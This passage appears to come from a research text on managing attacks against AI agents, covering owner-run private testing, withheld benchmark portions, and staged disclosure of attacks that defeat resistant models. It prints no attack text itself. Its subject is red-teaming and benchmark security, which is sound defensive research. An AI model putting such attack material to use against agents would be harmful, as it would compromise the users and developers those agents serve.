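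- **Testing by the attack's owner:** ask other teams to send their weights and harness, run the attack for them and return only the counts. Inviting their agents to visit a test page wouldn't keep the text secret, because their own logs would record it.
- **A reserved portion:** publish some attacks and keep the rest for later tests, as AgentHarm's developers did with 30% of their tasks. Otherwise developers can train on the whole set, and a good score no longer says much about unfamiliar attacks.

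Having the owner of the attack material run the tests works especially well for open-weight agents, since anyone can give the owner a complete copy of the agent to test privately. Testing a closed agent means sending the attacks through the company's servers, where the company can read them and train against them.

If an attack is easy to rediscover, the simplest choice is to publish its text with the paper. An attack that defeats the most resistant models should go first to the models' developers and then to vetted researchers. Wider publication can wait until the attack fails on the versions most people run. In the meantime, the team should leave a copy with an institution that will outlast the project, so that others can still check the published success rate.
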